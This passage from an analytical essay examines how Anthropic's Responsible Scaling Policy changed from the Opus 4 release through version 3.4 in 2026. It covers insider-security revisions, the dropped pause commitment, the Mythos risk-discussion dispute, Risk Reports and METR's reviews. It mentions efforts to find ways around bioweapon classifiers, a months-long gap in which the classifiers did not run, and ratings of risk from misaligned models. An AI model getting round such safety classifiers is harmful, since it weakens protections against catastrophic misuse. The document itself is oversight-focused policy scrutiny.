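The release of Opus 4 is also the best example from this period of a promise kept. Under the RSP, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesize "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

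Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and rewards for people who found ways around them. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". No regulator could have forced it to act. The safeguards resembled the plans Anthropic had published in October 2024. Lovely, despite his criticism, wrote that the company appeared to be following through on most of its commitments.

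But eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed what ASL-3 security required. The standard still covered theft of model weights by "internal employees", but version 2.2 rewrote the footnote containing the exceptions. Anthropic had previously promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

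The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access and has nothing to do with skill:

| Type of insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process model weights, and cannot request it | Covered | Covered |
| Has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access | Mostly covered | Excluded |
| Works for a foreign state, with great sophistication | Excluded | Excluded |

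An ordinary engineer who can ask for an hour's access thus counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic did not publish how many employees fall into this group or what "systems that process model weights" includes. In October 2024, it had planned to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve. Those controls may well exist and work, but the standard no longer requires Anthropic to show that they would stop the people with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

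Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its updates page, and this time it posted a redline. The change could be minor if few people can request access, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is. The standard still requires protection against organized criminals, who would gain an employee's access by taking over the employee's account. Anthropic also requires ASL-3 security for a future model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and other AI developers would have strong reasons to steal such a model.

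If Anthropic could have met the old standard, it is unclear why it changed the standard that week. If it couldn't, it may have been out of compliance for a time, depending on when it decided that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4, though the policy also allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Outsiders have no evidence of a breach but can't rule one out, so the security promise belongs with the changed promises, and the decision to apply ASL-3 belongs with the kept ones.

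In July 2025, with the new safeguards in place, The Midas Project still faulted the RSP for a lack of rigor, and Stein-Perlman still scored Anthropic low on preventing misuse. The RSP called for Anthropic to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required security report without testing whether an employee could steal the weights.

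## What did outsiders find after Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026?

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and already had a framework, its RSP. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and the RSP stayed voluntary. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, called the new document "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. California can therefore fine Anthropic up to $1 million for violating the new framework, but not for violating the more detailed RSP.

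In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted the RSP to stay focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk, and that it defines such risk differently from laws like SB 53. That is a fair reason to have two documents. A company that could be fined over every detail might also publish fewer details. But Anthropic's reason doesn't explain the lack of binding safeguards in the legal document, which Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed to be easy to comply with. Having two documents also let Anthropic rewrite the RSP on February 24, 2026, without changing anything California could enforce.

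### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Until then, Anthropic had promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained that promise. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

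The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including the company's own chief executive and hackers backed by major governments, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess its models' behavior and get better at attacking its own safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

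Anthropic replaced the pause with new duties to inform the public. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers how dangerous its models are, whether they have crossed any thresholds and where its safeguards differed from earlier descriptions. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if Anthropic decides that the report covers "highly capable" models and that the company has removed information readers need to judge its conclusions.

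Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it grades itself and does not treat as hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists some successes so far, including a goal due in January 2027 that Anthropic says it completed in October 2026. The goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the participants in its public bounty program. Anthropic keeps the original wording and target date of each old goal online, so outsiders can see whether it made the goals easier.

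Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

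### The argument over the pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But once its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models had arrived by the time the studies finished. It also said that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that a company couldn't achieve some of the security that later levels might require on its own. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

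Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, argued that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. His argument is still awkward for the company, because the people who felt the pressure also interpreted the tests.

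Anthropic also points out that it always meant the RSP to be a "living document", and the 2023 text did provide for amendments. But version 3.0 was the first to drop the commitment to pause, which GovAI traces from the first version through 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. GovAI also notes that company frameworks like the RSP became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws rely heavily on what companies choose to promise, so a weaker RSP could matter well beyond Anthropic.

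Gallagher's criticism overlaps with Kaplan's defense. She writes that the RSP failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", and quotes a July 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She proposes that an outside body write the standards, much as a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes American accounting rules. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old promises, and he sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy. He expects the policy to have some influence on Anthropic, but he reads its exact wording less closely than he normally would.

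Kaplan is probably right that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors keep going, but Anthropic could have foreseen this just as easily in 2023, when it promised to pause and used the promise to show that it was serious. It also gave up the promise before losing anything by it, acknowledging in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which responsible companies stop and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

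### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic dropped the pause from the RSP, but it had separately promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. That promise still stands, and it has no exception for competition.

Version 3.0 fits that promise poorly. It sets out a procedure for going ahead when the risk from AI across the industry is high, on the grounds that Anthropic adds relatively little to it. Anthropic must then compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits, describe its efforts to get governments to act, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure is serious, but Anthropic would use it to decide whether to proceed in circumstances where the Seoul text may require the company to stop.

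Anthropic could answer that signatories may change their approaches if they explain why, and that it explained its changes at length. That allowance plausibly covers new tests and different safeguards, but applying it to the strongest promise in the agreement is a stretch. Still, Anthropic would break the Seoul promise by proceeding with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, not merely by writing a weaker policy. It has so far judged the risks from its models to be low.

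### A compliance check on Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders first checked the new policy in detail within weeks. Anthropic began using the model Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect. On April 7 it announced that it was giving the model to selected organizations to find security flaws in important software, and published a discussion of the model's risks. Many of the launch partners, who included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks.

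Section 3.1 of the policy required such a discussion in two cases:

- **Public deployment:** Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report.
- **Internal use:** Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It then has 30 days to publish.

A forum post titled *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* applied both rules to the dates. The first depends on the meaning of "publicly deploy", which Anthropic never defined:

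| Possible meaning | When the duty arose | Was April 7 on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Any access outside Anthropic | When the launch partners got access, weeks earlier | No |
| Access for a wider group of over 40 organizations | When that group got access, on an unknown date | Only if the group got access that day |
| Access for the general public | It never arose | Yes, since no deadline applied |

The post's author favored the first meaning and concluded that Anthropic had probably broken the rule. The main evidence is the model's documentation, in which Anthropic cites the public-deployment rule and describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic seems to have treated a limited release as a public one. If so, it is hard to see why access for 40 organizations would count as public and access for some of the world's largest software companies would not.

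One commenter disagreed, saying that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model. In this view, Anthropic may have copied the passage from an older document, or drafted it when it still planned a general release. Another commenter replied that Anthropic too often implies a promise, then retreats to a narrower reading when someone points out that it broke the promise. The ordinary meaning of "public" favors Anthropic, but Anthropic's own use of the rule counts against it. Anthropic therefore probably broke the rule. The breach would have been a delay of several weeks in publishing a document that rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

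It is less clear whether the discussion was late under the second rule. It was due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model posed significant additional risks, but the policy set no deadline for that decision. If Anthropic had decided on February 24, the discussion would have been due around March 25. The April 7 discussion was on time if Anthropic decided on March 9 or later, or if it never reached that conclusion.

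It is also unclear whether the risks were "significant". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and its answer was that Anthropic had probably broken this rule too, based on Anthropic's admission that it had not known how risky Mythos Preview was when it first deployed the model internally. The author thought a very low risk could rise without the increase being significant, and left the question open. The author considered the dispute rather unimportant to the danger from AI, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist when the stakes are higher.

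### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, and two of the revisions changed the rules at issue. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, compares internal models with those in earlier Risk Reports instead of with Anthropic's public models. Version 3.3 reworked the rules on when to publish an analysis of an individual model. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding that an internal model is risky enough to count, so the same dispute could arise again.

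Other changes strengthened outside checks. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. However, it now has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Those employees can object if the public version hides too much.

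Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. After comments from readers, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. If a combined measure of computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

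Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose that without AI, growth would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. This is twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected, because two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9) happen in one, so it could have counted under version 3.1. It doesn't count under version 3.4, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which AI may not cause if it only offsets a slowdown. That reason is coherent, but it means AI could be responsible for much of Anthropic's progress without crossing the threshold.

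### Outside readings of the Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the section on automated research, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

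The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and disclosed that for 11 months Anthropic had not run its bioweapon classifiers on exchanges between its models and contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put the number at 133 million. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively revised its February assessment of the risk for the worse. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

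Anthropic may have broken the promise it made in the February rewrite to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, which include these classifiers. It activated those safeguards in May 2025, so the gap probably extended past the rewrite. But both the old and the new policy allowed different safeguards for trusted users, and contractors may have qualified. Either way, Anthropic failed to notice for months that an important safeguard was off. Watchdogs could not have found this by comparing versions of the policy. It came to light in a type of report that version 3.0 had introduced.

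In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in its August report but did not change its conclusions. He also found it odd that Anthropic did not include cyberattacks among the main risks it assessed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review, and he thought it should next time.

On November 5, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

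Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, where Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But they make it unclear whether the next Risk Report needs an outside review, because the policy requires one only if the report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold.

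The filing supports both sides of the argument over the pause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model crossed a similar threshold without security strong enough to prevent theft by governments. In 2026, Anthropic announced the crossing before any released model had clearly reached the threshold. Under Karnofsky's argument, we would expect such candor when an admission has milder consequences, and this one no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

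Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented both steps as voluntary. They show that Anthropic is willing to pause without a rule requiring it, at least for a while. But it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no earlier promise to check that decision against.

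### METR's access

Someone inside Anthropic could answer many of the questions that the watchdogs could not, because internal records should show when each organization got Mythos Preview, when Anthropic assessed the model's risks, and whether a classifier was running on a given day. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of its AI research was done by AI.

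On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Unlike bank examiners, none of these evaluators, including METR, has legal power over the company, and METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to keep its access.

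In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly how much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. METR saw the redacted evidence but still couldn't resolve every question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

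METR's two November reports also assess how dangerous and how fast Anthropic's research has become. A separate third-party review, which Anthropic must commission about once a year, checks whether the company kept each promise in the RSP. The RSP doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results of that review.
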